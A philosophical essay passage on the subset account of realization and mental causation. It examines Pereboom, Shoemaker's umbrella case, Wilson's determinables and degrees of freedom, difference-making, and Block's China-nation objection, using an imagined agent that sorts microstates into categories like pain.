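Derk Pereboom solves the exclusion problem without shared token powers. In *Nonreductive Physicalism* (2005), he asks us to imagine that a mental state had used a few different neural pathways. Ann's thirst, for example, could have been the very same thirst had its particles been arranged slightly differently, but the particles' token powers would have been different. Since the thirst's powers could have existed without the token microphysical powers that actually underlie them, Pereboom concludes that the two are not identical. The microphysical powers *constitute* the thirst's powers, much as a lump of clay constitutes a statue.

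Pereboom then argues that constitution removes the competition between causes as well as identity would. At the moment Ann reaches, her thirst's powers and the microphysical powers consist of the same material. Identity would also require them to coincide at every other time and in every other possible situation. He finds it hard to see how a merely possible difference between them could make them compete now.

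This is persuasive about competition, but the argument against identity is open to a reply. In *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism*, Tiehen accepts that his pain could have had a different physical basis and that its physical token could not have been of another physical type, but he still identifies the pain with the token. He thinks that claims about what could have happened to the pain concern possible things that resemble it mentally, while claims about what could have happened to the physical token concern possible things that resemble it physically. Both of the claims he accepts can therefore be true of one thing.

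Baysan's conclusion that a realizer inherits every power of what it realizes may hold even if Pereboom is right. Baysan complains that Pereboom simply assumes constitution, but that complaint is unfair to the argument about neural pathways. Baysan's argument shows only that everything with C-fibre stimulation has the power to cry. This claim is about a type of power, so it leaves open whether a crying person has one token of that power or two.

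If mental powers also differ in type from physical ones, however, pain's powers will not be on any microstate's list, and R(M) will be empty. The agent would need a new rule:

R′(M) = {*x* : for every power in Pow(M), some powers in Pow(*x*) constitute it}

To apply the new rule, an agent has to know when some powers constitute another. *Pereboom's Robust Non-reductive Physicalism*, a critical paper on his 2011 book, quotes his definition. On this definition, *x* materially constitutes *y* when *x* makes up *y* and materially coincides with it, *x* could not exist at that time without doing so, and *y* could exist without *x* making it up. Pereboom treats the core of "made up of" as primitive, so it can't be analysed further. The second condition requires that *x* guarantee *y*, so an agent can't use the definition to find out whether a strange microstate guarantees pain.

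Pereboom suggests that different creatures might share an internal structure more abstract than any pattern of neurons. A ball piston engine has parts of particular shapes and rigidities in a particular arrangement, but engineers could make those parts from various materials. This internal arrangement gives every such engine the same causal powers. Likewise, a dog and a person who both believe that cats are nearby might have a common internal structure, and a silicon copy of a brain might have it too. Whether a human and an octopus have the same structure depends on how abstractly one describes it, and Pereboom requires only that the structures be similar enough at "a certain level of abstraction".

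### The umbrella case

The subset account faces a further difficulty even if everyone agrees about identity and constitution. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, McLaughlin uses an example from Shoemaker's 2007 book against the account.

Someone who believes it is raining, believes umbrellas keep off rain and wants to keep dry will take an umbrella when going out. Suppose that in one kind of creature the physical property P1 realizes the belief that it is raining, and P2, P3 and P4 realize the other relevant beliefs and desires. P1 produces umbrella-taking by combining with them. In a second kind of creature, a different property, Pw, realizes the belief that it is raining and produces umbrella-taking by combining with Px, Py and Pz. Neither kind of creature can have the other's physical properties.

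The belief itself occurs in both kinds of creature, so it can combine with either group of partners:

| | Leads to umbrella-taking with P2, P3 and P4 | Leads to umbrella-taking with Px, Py and Pz |
|---|---|---|
| The belief that it is raining | yes | yes |
| P1 | yes | no |
| Pw | no | yes |

The belief has two powers here, but each of its supposed realizers has only one of them, so neither P1 nor Pw realizes the belief under the subset account. An agent that applied R(M) would get an empty realizer set and conclude that nobody has ever believed it was raining.

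The same difficulty arises for pain, because its effects also depend on what else is going on in the creature's mind. For example, pain leads to wincing only if no stronger desire interferes. The difficulty mostly doesn't arise for corkscrews, because they all interact with the same things, hands and corks.

P1 never combines with Px, Py and Pz, so it is trivially true that it never combines with them without producing umbrella-taking. This isn't enough to give P1 the missing power, because the same is true of a lump of granite, which doesn't have that power.

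Baysan's rule that a property has only the powers natural law gives to all its bearers suggests another solution. Creatures of the second kind believe that it is raining but cannot act on the belief by way of P2, P3 and P4, so the power to combine with those properties does not belong to the belief. By the same reasoning, neither does the power to combine with Px, Py and Pz. The belief's profile then includes neither set of powers, so P1 and Pw no longer lack any power they need to realize it. But if the agent lists powers only by the physical properties they combine with, it may find none that all believers share. The profile would then be empty, and anything would count as believing that it is raining.

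### Higher-level partners

The obvious remedy is to describe the power by the mental states it combines with. P1 and Pw both have the power to produce umbrella-taking when combined with *the desire to keep dry* and *the belief that umbrellas keep off rain*. Shoemaker seems to have had something like this in mind, since he wrote that P1's power to combine with P2, P3 and P4 "will amount to" having the belief's power. McLaughlin notes that Shoemaker also spoke of a property having a causal feature *in virtue of* a feature of its realizer, but did not explain when this happens.

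One can get the same result in purely physical terms by listing the partners as alternatives. P1 and Pw then each lead to umbrella-taking whenever they occur with "P2, P3 and P4, or Px, Py and Pz", because P1 can occur only with the first group and Pw only with the second. They therefore share a power, and R(M) admits both. But to write the list, the agent must already know which physical properties realize the desire to keep dry in each kind of creature.

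The agent could try to identify all the states at once, as Lewis did with Ramsey's technique. Take a simpler case in which the belief and a single desire together lead to umbrella-taking, and a creature takes an umbrella whenever it is in both of two physical states, *p* and *q*. The description fits equally well whether *p* is the belief and *q* the desire or the other way round. Each new kind of creature doubles the number of solutions, so ten kinds allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Adding that rain causes the belief but not the desire would leave only one solution. The agent would then have to find rain in its new model, in addition to umbrellas and umbrella-taking, but rain is easier to find than beliefs.

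Higher-level descriptions work better where the agent can identify the effect independently. Vitamin B12, which Wilson discusses in her reply to another critic, comes in four chemical forms that can each perform its biochemical functions, including helping to make DNA. The four forms have different powers when each reaction is described atom by atom, but they share a power when the effect is described as the production of DNA. An agent can tell whether the body has produced DNA without a prior list of vitamins.

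Tiehen has a more radical way to give all cases of a mental kind the same powers. Suppose that pain keeps people awake when the physical type P2 realizes it but not when P1 does. Tiehen holds that every pain has the power to cause sleep loss *if P2 realizes it*. Pains that P1 realizes have this power too, but are not in a position to exercise it. Pains then have more powers than their realizers, the reverse of the subset account. On this view, everyone in the umbrella case who believes that it is raining would have both powers in the table.

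Tiehen recognizes that the method may prove too much. Call anything that is either an alligator or an apple an "applegator". By similar reasoning, the apple in a lunchbox has the power to devour people if its being an applegator is realized by an alligator. He blocks this conclusion by denying powers to types that are not natural kinds, but he doesn't analyze what makes something a natural kind. This is a fair reply to Kim, who was trying to show that pain could not be a natural kind, but it doesn't help an agent that has lost its list of kinds and hoped to recover it from the powers.

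### Splitting a power

The power *a* was the power to pull away from whatever is injuring the creature. Suppose that some creatures pull away from both damaging heat and damaging cold, while those in m2 and m6 pull away only from heat. One can then split *a* into a warm form and a cold form. Under the profile {a, b}, membership depends on how much of *a* a creature must have:

| Microstate | Pulls away from heat | Pulls away from cold | Cries out | If *a* requires both forms | If the warm form suffices |
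|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | yes | yes | yes | in | in |
| m2 | yes | no | yes | out | in |
| m3 | yes | yes | yes | in | in |
| m4 | yes | yes | no | out | out |
| m5 | no | no | yes | out | out |
| m6 | yes | no | yes | out | in |

If *a* requires both forms, the realizer set is m1 and m3. If the warm form is enough, the set is m1, m2, m3 and m6. In both columns, the creatures have the same abilities and the profile is {a, b}.

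Theories of powers do not settle which column is right. *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers* (Carruth 2018) distinguishes several ways of telling powers apart. On a *single-track* view, each power has one kind of manifestation and, on the standard version, one kind of trigger. Pulling away from heat and pulling away from cold are then two powers. The adult in m1 has both, and the baby in m2 has only the first. On a *multi-track* view, a single power can have many triggers and manifestations. A ball's roundness might be one power to roll, to dent clay and to reflect light in a certain pattern. The adult may then have one power that responds to both heat and cold, and the baby a different power that responds only to heat. They would share no power to pull away, although both pull away from a hot stove, and a profile based on the adult would exclude the baby.

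Carruth also separates views on which a trigger sets off a single power from views on which several powers always work together. On the second kind of view, two powers with all the same manifestations can still differ by having different partners, as P1 and Pw do. Carruth says that philosophers who hold different views will disagree about how many powers a thing has, and sometimes about what would count as evidence for a new one, but he does not argue for any of these views.

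The baby with a burnt hand is a clear case of pain, so *a* cannot require both forms. But imagine a seventh microstate, m7, in which a person with damaged nerves cries out and pulls away from ice but not from a flame. If the warm form is necessary, this person is not in pain while holding the ice, which is hard to believe. The agent would do better to say that *either* form suffices, which gives m1, m2, m3, m6 and m7.

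The subset rule cannot produce that set from the split powers. The set's five members share only the power of crying out, which m5 also has, though it is outside the set. The rule can require several powers together but cannot accept one power in place of another, so before applying it the agent has to treat pulling away from heat or from cold as a single power, the coarse power *a*.

The requirement that a test not vary with mere redescription is therefore harder to meet than it first seemed. Renaming the microstates still makes no difference, but replacing one word for an ability with two words for its forms can change which creatures count as being in pain, unless the agent also knows how to rewrite the profile. The agent could divide the warm form again by temperature, until only creatures with exactly the adult's thresholds had the adult's powers. It could also merge *a* with every other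 response to damage, in which case a smoke alarm would have the merged ability.

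## Do determinables, degrees of freedom or difference-making draw a firmer boundary?

An agent can compare sets of powers to work out which microstates belong to a category only after it has chosen a profile of powers and decided how finely to divide them. Several philosophers hold that a realizer must meet further conditions besides having all the powers of the property it realizes, and those conditions might settle both choices.

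### Red, scarlet and a trained pigeon

Red is a determinable and scarlet is one of its determinates, which means that being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Red is in turn a determinate of being coloured. Anything scarlet must be red, anything red must have some particular shade, and nothing can be both scarlet and maroon all over.

In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed that mental properties are determinables of the physical properties that realize them. His best-known example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, who pecks when shown a scarlet triangle. The triangle is red by being scarlet, so its redness and its scarlet colour do not compete to cause the peck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* quotes Yablo's remark that determinables and their determinates "are guaranteed to be on the same team". If Ann's thirst is a determinable of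 her brain state, the two do not compete to make her reach for the water either.

On this view, a microstate realizes pain if being in it is a specific way of being in pain. Pain can have many realizers for the same reason that red can have many shades. But to sort microstates, the agent has to recognize when being in one is a specific way of being in pain.

In 2006, Eric Funkhouser treated hue, saturation and brightness as the axes of a space in which each exact shade is a point and red is a region. One property determines another if they have the same axes and the same fixed features (as all triangles have three sides), and the region of the first is a proper part of the region of the second. A shade's three values can then be used to check whether it is red, but only if someone has already drawn the region for red. As stated, the conditions would also allow scarlet and navy to be determinates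 of a property whose region combines the two.

Ingvar Johansson's account, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a rule for finding boundaries. Any two determinates of the same determinable are connected by a continuous series of intermediate cases, whereas no series of colours leads to a shape. Johansson therefore accepts only the broadest determinables, such as colour, shape and smell, and regards narrower ones like red as "man-made constructions". The rule is principled but would badly fail the agent. The positions and momenta of particles vary continuously, so tiny changes can lead from a person with a burnt hand to a cloud of vapour made of the same particles. By Johansson's rule, there is no boundary between them, even though the cloud is clearly not in pain.

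### Is a brain state a way of being in pain?

The usual objection to Yablo is that mental properties have only mental determinates. A pain can be throbbing, dull or searing, and these are ways of being in pain just as scarlet is a way of being red. Douglas Ehring argued that a pain could be completely specific in how it feels. If brain states were determinates of pain, they would make even this pain more specific. Sven Walter added that two different physical realizers can be exactly alike mentally, whereas two determinates of red always differ in colour.

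Wilson replied in 2009 with the example of metamerism, in which two colours match in hue, saturation and brightness but differ physically. She concluded that a property can have physical dimensions as well as familiar ones such as hue, and that different sciences can recognize different dimensions. A searing pain might be completely specific for psychology while neuroscience distinguishes several physical versions of it.

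This is a good defence of the claim that pains can have physical determinates, but it concerns how finely to divide pains, not what counts as pain. Psychologists and neuroscientists could divide human pains differently and still disagree among themselves about whether an octopus feels pain.

*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) also objects that determinates of one determinable must exclude each other, that no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable, and that mental and physical properties violate both conditions. The agent's realizers satisfy the first condition, because they are complete configurations and nothing can be in two of those at once. If the second condition held, each microstate would belong to a single category (apart from chains such as scarlet, red and coloured), and the agent would not have to choose among several. But Haug's example of a brain state that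 realizes both acute pain and high vigilance suggests that it does not hold.

### The powers left over

Wilson also defines determination in terms of powers. Her first version only repeats the subset condition, so it draws no new boundary. In 2009 she added that the set of powers the determinate has and the determinable lacks must not itself belong to any property.

The addition excludes conjunctive properties, such as being in pain and weighing seventy kilograms, because the powers left after removing those of pain belong to a separate property, weighing seventy kilograms.

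Frugé objects that the leftover powers always belong to some property, namely the restricted property of having at least those powers. On Wilson's revised definition, nothing would then be a determinate of anything, not even scarlet of red. The objection succeeds unless Wilson can say which sets of powers do not correspond to properties.

She could borrow Shoemaker's condition that a set of powers corresponds to a property only if the set contains every power that its members entail. Suppose every set that meets this condition corresponds to a property, and the laws of nature allow only the six microstates from the earlier tables. If the profile for pain is {a, b}, the results for the four microstates that have both powers are as follows.

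| Microstate | Powers left over | Further powers they entail | Is the leftover set a property? | Determinate of pain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | c | a | no | yes |
| m2 | d | b | no | yes |
| m3 | c, d | a, b | no | yes |
| m6 | e | none | yes | no |

The revised definition now has determinates, but it excludes m6, even though a creature in m6 pulls away from injury and cries out, just as the burnt baby in m2 does. It excludes m6 only because the creature's nerve cells take up a tracer. Creatures in m4 and m5 share that power but lack at least one of pain's two powers. But taking up a tracer does not stop a burn from hurting. The subset rule R(M) handles this case better because it ignores extra powers.

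### Four particles and a hinge

In 2010 Wilson proposed an account that an agent could apply by counting parameters instead of powers. A degree of freedom is, roughly, an independent parameter needed to specify the states on which a thing's law-governed behaviour depends. Emery (2024), in *Metaphysical Emergence within Physics*, quotes Wilson's condition that a higher-level entity must have at least one state that takes strictly fewer degrees of freedom to specify than the corresponding state of the system it depends on. Emery suspects that many philosophers of physics would rather avoid the debate about what powers are, and they already know how to count degrees of freedom.

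For example, four particles need three coordinates each, or 12 in total. They form six pairs, so there are six distances between them. If bonds fix all six distances and the particles do not lie in one plane, each fixed distance removes one independent coordinate, which leaves 12 − 6 = 6 degrees of freedom. PTC's *About Degrees of Freedom*, a page from a software manual, gives the same number for any rigid body that is free to move, three of translation and three of rotation.

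If the particles are A, B, C and D, removing the bond between C and D leaves 12 − 5 = 7 degrees of freedom. The triangles ABC and ABD are still rigid but can fold along their shared side AB, and the angle between them is the seventh degree of freedom.

If every bond has length 1, C and D can be up to √3 (about 1.73) apart. When they are 1 apart, the hinge has the same shape as the rigid body, so the agent can't distinguish them by the particles' positions at that moment. It has to use the forces between the particles to work out how they could move.

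The number of degrees of freedom stays fairly stable when a system is redescribed. Georgia Tech teaching material describes a mass that moves in a plane at a fixed distance from a point. Its position takes one independent parameter, whether an engineer uses a horizontal coordinate, a vertical one or an angle. Lists of powers change more easily under redescription, as splitting the power to pull away showed.

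Some unusual relabellings change the count. For example, interleaving the digits of 12 coordinates produces a single number that still identifies each configuration. To rule this out, the agent can require nearby configurations to keep nearby labels. This restriction is reasonable because the laws of motion depend on which configurations are near each other.

A bigger problem is that atoms in real solids vibrate, so no distance between them is completely fixed. A strict count for four atoms therefore still gives 12 degrees of freedom. Suppose that five of the six distances between them vary by 1 per cent and the sixth varies by 10 per cent. An agent that ignores variations below half a per cent will count 12. If it ignores those below 5 per cent, it will count seven and find a hinge, and if it ignores those below 20 per cent, it will count six and find a rigid body. The result depends on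 the tolerance, and facts about the atoms don't determine which tolerance to use.

Emery raises a related doubt using the example of her coffee mug. One can usually predict what the mug will do without knowing the position and momentum of each of its particles, but according to physics there is a tiny probability that the particles will move so that the mug rises from the table. Emery observes that if a parameter drops out whenever it is very unlikely to matter, then emergence may come in degrees, and a school bus may be more emergent than a mug. Degrees would be acceptable in a theory of emergence, but a test for membership would also need a threshold.

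### Which categories have constraints?

Even with a tolerance in place, the number of degrees of freedom is a poor guide to most categories. A chair, a boulder and a plain T-shaped corkscrew each have six if they are rigid. A waiter's corkscrew has at least seven because its screw folds out. An agent that sorted objects by this number would therefore separate the two corkscrews and group the plain one with chairs and boulders.

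The agent could look at the constraints themselves instead of the number of parameters they leave free. This works for categories defined by how their parts are held together, such as rigid bodies and hinges. It works less well for corkscrews, because many different arrangements of rigid parts can draw a cork. Pain is harder still, because people, octopuses and any silicon creature in pain would share no obvious constraint on how their particles move.

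In her *Précis*, Wilson applies degrees of freedom to complex systems and to the ordinary objects that classical mechanics describes, but she relies on functional roles for artifacts such as tables and on determinables for conscious states such as pain. In her replies to critics, she says that she largely leaves it to scientists to discover which features there are. She suggests that constraints explain some features and evolution explains others, and she doubts that a single explanation will cover them all. This approach is reasonable in a theory of emergence, but an agent that wants to reduce pain would have to go back to determinables. Wilson's definition of determinables either repeats the subset condition or needs a separate account of which sets of powers are properties.

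The limitation comes partly from the definition, which covers only law-governed behaviour. Emery finds this restriction surprising and suggests counting the parameters relevant to any behaviour that has an explanation, whether or not laws govern it. Her proposal would include many more categories, but the agent would then have to choose which behaviour to explain.

Whether a parameter is irrelevant depends on the effect being considered, as Wilson's example of an electrically charged metal sphere shows. The electric field of a collection of free particles depends on every charge among them, but the field of the sphere depends only on the charges at its surface, so a description of the field can omit the charges inside. The sphere's weight, however, depends on the particles inside as much as on those at the surface.

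### Proportional causes

Difference-making accounts start from an effect. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, pecks at a scarlet triangle. She would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, but not at a blue one, so citing the triangle's being scarlet is too specific and citing its being coloured is not specific enough. Yablo said that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including what the effect required and leaving out what it did not. The triangle's redness is proportional to Sophie's peck. If her trainers had taught her to peck only at scarlet things, its being scarlet would have been the proportional cause, although the triangle would have been the same.

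Christian List and Peter Menzies developed this idea into a test in 2009. A property F makes a difference to an effect E if and only if:

1. if F were present, E would occur, and
2. if F were absent, E would not occur.

Checking the first condition means considering both the actual situation and nearby ones in which F is present in a slightly different way. List and Menzies call a causal relation *realization-insensitive* if the effect would still occur after small changes in how the cause is realized. Wilson describes such a case when she says that she would have reached for her Fresca even if her thirst had been realized differently. In such cases, the thirst makes a difference to the reaching but the exact brain state does not, because without that brain state a slightly different one would have led to the same reach.

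Schroer, in *Can determinable properties earn their keep?*, gives the example of a building that can survive any earthquake below magnitude 5 but will collapse in any earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. An earthquake of magnitude 5.4 strikes and the building collapses. The earthquake's being 5 or more made a difference to whether the building collapsed, but its being exactly 5.4 did not, since the building would also have collapsed at 5.3.

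The relevant category of earthquakes depends on the effect. If the building's chimney falls at magnitude 4.5 and a nearby bridge fails at magnitude 6, the relevant category is different for each.

| Magnitude | Chimney falls | Building collapses | Bridge fails | Building collapses exactly as it did at 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5.3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5.4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
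| 6.2 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each column groups the same four earthquakes differently. The last column is based on Schroer's distinction between the general event of the building's collapse and the specific way it collapsed. If the effect includes where every brick landed, the exact earthquake does matter.

Choosing an effect does not always determine a single category either. Suppose the category is earthquakes *between 5 and 9*. The actual magnitude was 5.4, so the closest earthquakes outside this range are slightly below 5, and the building would have survived those. The category therefore passes List and Menzies's test. So does *5 or more*, but only *5 or more* includes an earthquake of magnitude 9.2. The test covers only situations close to the actual one, so it cannot settle where the category ends further away. The agent can instead apply the two conditions to every possible earthquake.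 Only *5 or more* then passes, because it contains all the earthquakes that would destroy the building and no others.

### Is proportionality only about explanation?

Shoemaker used proportionality to defend the subset account against the charge that a pain and its realizer both cause the same wince. He argued that redness has the powers relevant to Sophie's peck, while scarlet has too many others, so only the redness caused it. Schroer asks whether the nature of causation supports this defence, that is, whether determinables cause effects that their determinates do not also cause.

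Schroer's answer depends on what causation is. If causation is counterfactual dependence, so that an effect would not have occurred without its cause, then the earthquake of 5 or more caused the collapse and the 5.4 earthquake did not. But Schroer argues that on this view an effect can have two causes without any difficulty, because it can depend on both. If causation is production, for instance the transfer of energy from cause to effect, then the 5.4 earthquake caused the collapse because it supplied the energy that brought the building down, even though a 5.3 earthquake would also have been enough. Schroer concludes that, as a solution to the problem of mental causation, the subset account is pointless on the first view, since there was no problem to solve, and fails on the second, which he favours.

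He also cites McLaughlin's suggestion that proportionality is a practical rule for giving good explanations, not a fact about causation. An engineer who asks why the building fell does not want the earthquake's magnitude to one decimal place, but a seismologist might.

An agent sorting microstates can accept most of this criticism. It wants to know which earthquakes would destroy the building, and that question has an answer even if proportionality is only a rule for explaining things. Production helps it very little, because tracing the energy back to the 5.4 earthquake shows what destroyed this building but not which other earthquakes would have done so. But McLaughlin's suggestion makes it harder to find a category that does not depend on anyone's interests, because if the right amount of detail depends on what someone wants explained, so does the boundary.

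Polger and Shapiro argue in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* that having many sciences is justified as long as each provides causal explanations, which they understand in terms of difference-making. They accept that the same things may have many good explanations, and that there could be more kinds of explanation than kinds of things. This is plausible, but it means that an agent cannot infer from a successful explanation in psychology or neuroscience that it has found the one category it valued.

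### When microscopic detail stops mattering

James Woodward, whose account of causal explanation Polger and Shapiro use, describes more generally when details do not matter. Microscopic variables are *conditionally irrelevant* to an effect, given some other variables, if changing the microscopic ones makes no difference to the effect while the others stay fixed. For example, given the temperature, volume and quantity of a dilute gas, exchanging the velocities of two molecules makes no difference to the pressure, though it may affect which molecule next hits a particular spot on the wall.

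Let *C*(*x*) be the category to which a description assigns the microstate *x*, and let *E*(*x*) say whether the effect follows from *x* in some fixed circumstances. If the laws are deterministic, microscopic detail is conditionally irrelevant when:

*C*(*x*) = *C*(*y*) implies *E*(*x*) = *E*(*y*)

In words, two microstates in the same category never differ in the effect. Many ways of sorting microstates meet this condition. One of them puts each microstate in its own category, so no detail can vary within a category. Proportionality can rule this out if the agent also requires the categories to be as broad as possible. For each effect, that leaves only the sorting that groups together all microstates with the same value of *E*.

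For the six microstates, the broadest groupings for several effects are these:

| Effect | Groups of microstates |
|---|---|
| Pulls away from injury | {m1, m2, m3, m4, m6} and {m5} |
| Cries out | {m1, m2, m3, m5, m6} and {m4} |
| Learns to avoid the cause | {m1, m3, m4} and {m2, m5, m6} |
| Pulls away, and cries out, as two separate effects | {m1, m2, m3, m6}, {m4} and {m5} |

The last row contains the realizer set for the profile {a, b}, because only the creatures in m1, m2, m3 and m6 produce both effects. Choosing these effects is the same as choosing that profile. The agent still has no reason to prefer these effects to learning, which would separate the burnt adult in m1 from the burnt baby in m2.

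Difference-making improves on the subset rule in two ways. It can define a category like *harmless* by grouping everything that does not cause harm, and it can treat different abilities as interchangeable. If the effects are crying out and pulling away from something damaging, whether hot or cold, the agent can include m7, the person who pulls away from ice but not from a flame. It does not matter whether anyone describes this person as having a warm power, a cold power or neither, because the effect determines which differences count.

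Once the agent has fixed an effect, the circumstances and the laws, difference-making therefore meets the first three of the four requirements. Whether it meets the fourth, agreement with clear cases, depends on the effect chosen. The choice is easy for corkscrews, since the effect is that a cork comes out of a bottle. For pain, an agent that chose crying out would have to conclude that gagging someone stops their pain. It could choose a longer list of effects, but each added effect can separate creatures that the shorter list grouped together. For example, specifying exactly how fast a hand moves away from a stove would separate almost any two people with burnt hands.

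## Does the test admit the wrong things or leave out the right ones?

Once the agent has chosen a profile and decided how finely to divide its powers, the rule R(M) classifies every microstate, and the agent can compare the results with clear cases. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block called a theory of mind *liberal* if it counts things without minds as having them, and *chauvinist* if it counts things with minds as lacking them. A rule for sorting painkillers or matches can make the same two mistakes.

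### Painkillers that kill

R(M) sets only a minimum, so extra powers never disqualify a microstate. This is usually right for pain. But suppose the agent also values painkillers, and the profile for painkillers contains only the power to stop a patient's pain within an hour. A lethal dose of morphine has that power, so the agent would count it as a painkiller and might hand it out.

One remedy is an upper limit. Let Max(M) be the set of all the powers that a member of M may have. The realizer set is then:

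{*x* : Pow(M) ⊆ Pow(*x*) ⊆ Max(M)}

In words, a microstate must have every power in the profile and no power outside the permitted set.

The permitted set has to be larger than the profile. None of the six microstates from the earlier tables has exactly the powers *a* (pulling away) and *b* (crying out), so a limit of {a, b} would leave pain with no realizers. The agent could also permit any selection of *c* (learning), *d* (sending current to an electrode) and *e* (taking up a tracer), which gives 2³ = 8 possible limits, each with a different realizer set. Only two admit both the burnt adult in m1, who has *c*, and the burnt baby in m2, who has *d*. These two differ over whether taking up a tracer disqualifies m6. Nobody has a reason to think it does, so pain does not seem to need an upper limit.

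Painkillers do need one, because the agent's goal is for patients to go on living without pain. The subset account could not provide this justification, since on that account realizers normally have powers that the realized property lacks.

The limit is hard to write down. A list of permitted powers would never end, because it would have to include even a tablet's power to roll off a table, taste bitter or dissolve in vinegar. A list of forbidden powers would be shorter, but it would admit any danger that nobody had thought of. The limit would also have to specify amounts, because even an ordinary dose of morphine can slow breathing a little, and forbidding that power outright would exclude the drug.

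The agent could instead put a more demanding power in the profile, such as the power to stop pain *in a patient who keeps breathing normally*. A lethal dose lacks this power, so the original rule excludes it without an upper limit, but the agent still has to know about the danger in advance. Neither a minimum nor a maximum can pick out a category fixed by history, such as an original painting, because a perfect copy can do everything the original can.

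### A billion people with radios

Block's best-known example of liberalism is a nation that imitates a mind. He imagined giving each of a billion people in China a two-way radio and a simple task, such as pressing a button when a certain signal arrives. Together they carry out the same table of states and transitions as a human mind, and the radios connect them to an artificial body. For an hour, the body behaves as a person would, pulling its hand away and crying out if someone burns it.

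With the profile {a, b}, the rule counts this system as being in pain. Block doubted that it would have any experiences. Some functionalists think it would, so the case is disputed, but an agent that shares Block's doubt will want to exclude the system.

Putnam had already tried to exclude something similar. He stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that are separately capable of it, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. This sets an upper limit on what the parts can do. Block replied with another invented case, in which tiny aliens build spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles, and a human traveller eats food made from them until they have replaced all the matter in the traveller's body. The traveller now has parts with minds, but would presumably still feel a burn. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that Putnam's limit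 has no justification beyond the examples he wanted to exclude.

If the nation feels nothing, it seems to lack something that a longer profile might include. Block suggested what that might be in a 2025 paper and discussed it with the physicist Sean Carroll in a January 2026 interview. He thinks consciousness may require a particular kind of realizer as well as the right role. One candidate, which he calls a speculation, is the way brains turn electrical signals within cells into chemical signals between cells and back again.

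Block cares about mechanisms rather than materials, so neurons that used different ions could be just as good if they worked in a similar way. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth defends a more thoroughly biological view, on which properties of life may be necessary for consciousness.

Since a mechanism does something, the agent can include it in a profile. Let *n* be the power to pass signals between cells electrochemically. The choice of profile then has these results:

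| System | Profile {a, b} | Profile {n} | Profile {a, b, n} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a burnt hand | in | in | in |
| Computer controlling an artificial body that pulls away and cries out | in | out | out |
| Simple animal with nerves that does neither | out | in | out |
| Lump of granite | out | out | out |

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the same tension in Block's paper, where giving priority to roles favours conscious AI and giving priority to realizers favours consciousness in simpler animals. The nation of radio operators is hard to place in the table because every citizen's brain has the power *n*. To exclude the nation, the agent must require electrochemical signals between the units that carry out the role, not just inside them.

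A critic might say that the realizer is only another role described one level down. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, Block admits that this can lead to an argument, but he thinks that anyone who keeps going down will eventually reach something that isn't computational. The agent can leave this dispute open, since R(M) compares powers whether or not they are computational.

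Applying the test requires deciding whether *n* belongs in the profile. Block told Carroll that for some processes, but not others, carrying out the computations involved amounts to carrying out the process. A machine that does this for reasoning is arguably reasoning, but one that does it for freezing need not freeze anything. Block thinks we don't know which of these consciousness resembles. He describes his biological hypothesis as no less plausible than its rival, but doesn't claim to have strong evidence for it.

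Clear cases also don't settle whether a profile should be based on role or mechanism. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports broad agreement among scientists that current AI systems are not conscious, but far less agreement on why. If these systems lack both the right role and the right mechanism, either profile will exclude them.

### Two functionalist replies

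Some functionalists deny that Block's nation could lack anything that matters. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, insists that he has not forgotten that pain is a feeling. He holds that pain's role includes making people judge that they are in pain and letting them recognize it when it returns. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, does not know what it is like. Lewis thinks this person lacks the abilities to recognize the taste, imagine it and predict their own reactions to it, and that there is no further fact about the taste that a theory of roles leaves out.

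If Lewis is right, the agent can capture the feeling of pain by adding such abilities to the profile. But the nation would have them too, since it copies the whole organization of a human mind. A newborn probably can't judge that it is in pain, so the longer profile may exclude the burnt baby in m2 while still admitting the nation.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues instead that systems like the nation could not play the role in the first place. Cao points out that, besides firing, brain cells affect one another through diffusing gases such as nitric oxide, and that star-shaped cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons. Molecules that supply cells with energy also carry signals. Philosophers often leave out these interactions when they picture a neuron as a switch that either fires or does not. Timing matters too, because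 a response that comes too late is a different behaviour. Including more of this detail in the role reduces the number of things that can fill it.

Even irrelevant features may be fixed in this way. A brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but Cao thinks it plausible that no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, a green duplicate of the brain would be impossible under the actual laws of nature. She uses the same reasoning against Blockhead, another of Block's imaginary systems, which produces intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. In her view, philosophers misdescribe such a system when they say it has the right functional organization.

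Cao's argument is a good reason to distrust thought experiments that stipulate a perfect functional copy. A billion people pressing buttons could hardly keep pace with a brain, let alone reproduce its chemistry. But the argument works only if the profile includes the chemistry. The powers *a* and *b* are coarse, and a fairly simple robot could have both. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about finding alternative realizers for very specific capacities, because fewer functional properties matter to them. She also takes no position on whether systems with the same organization have the same experiences.

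Adding detail also makes the profile more chauvinist. Cao accepts this and calls herself a "chauvinistic functionalist". A profile that included every chemical signal in a human brain would exclude the nation, but it might exclude octopuses too. Her argument does not specify how much detail to include.

### Does a feeling always show up in the powers?

Sven Walter raised a related objection to the subset account in 2010. A mental state might have only powers that its physical realizer also has, yet still have an experiential character over and above the physical, and comparing powers would not reveal this.

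Wilson relies here on her "Phenomenal Incorporation Thesis", the claim that differences in feeling always make some causal difference. A searing pain, for example, is harder to ignore than a dull one. She needs to claim only that the feeling and the powers go together under a given set of laws, not in every possible world.

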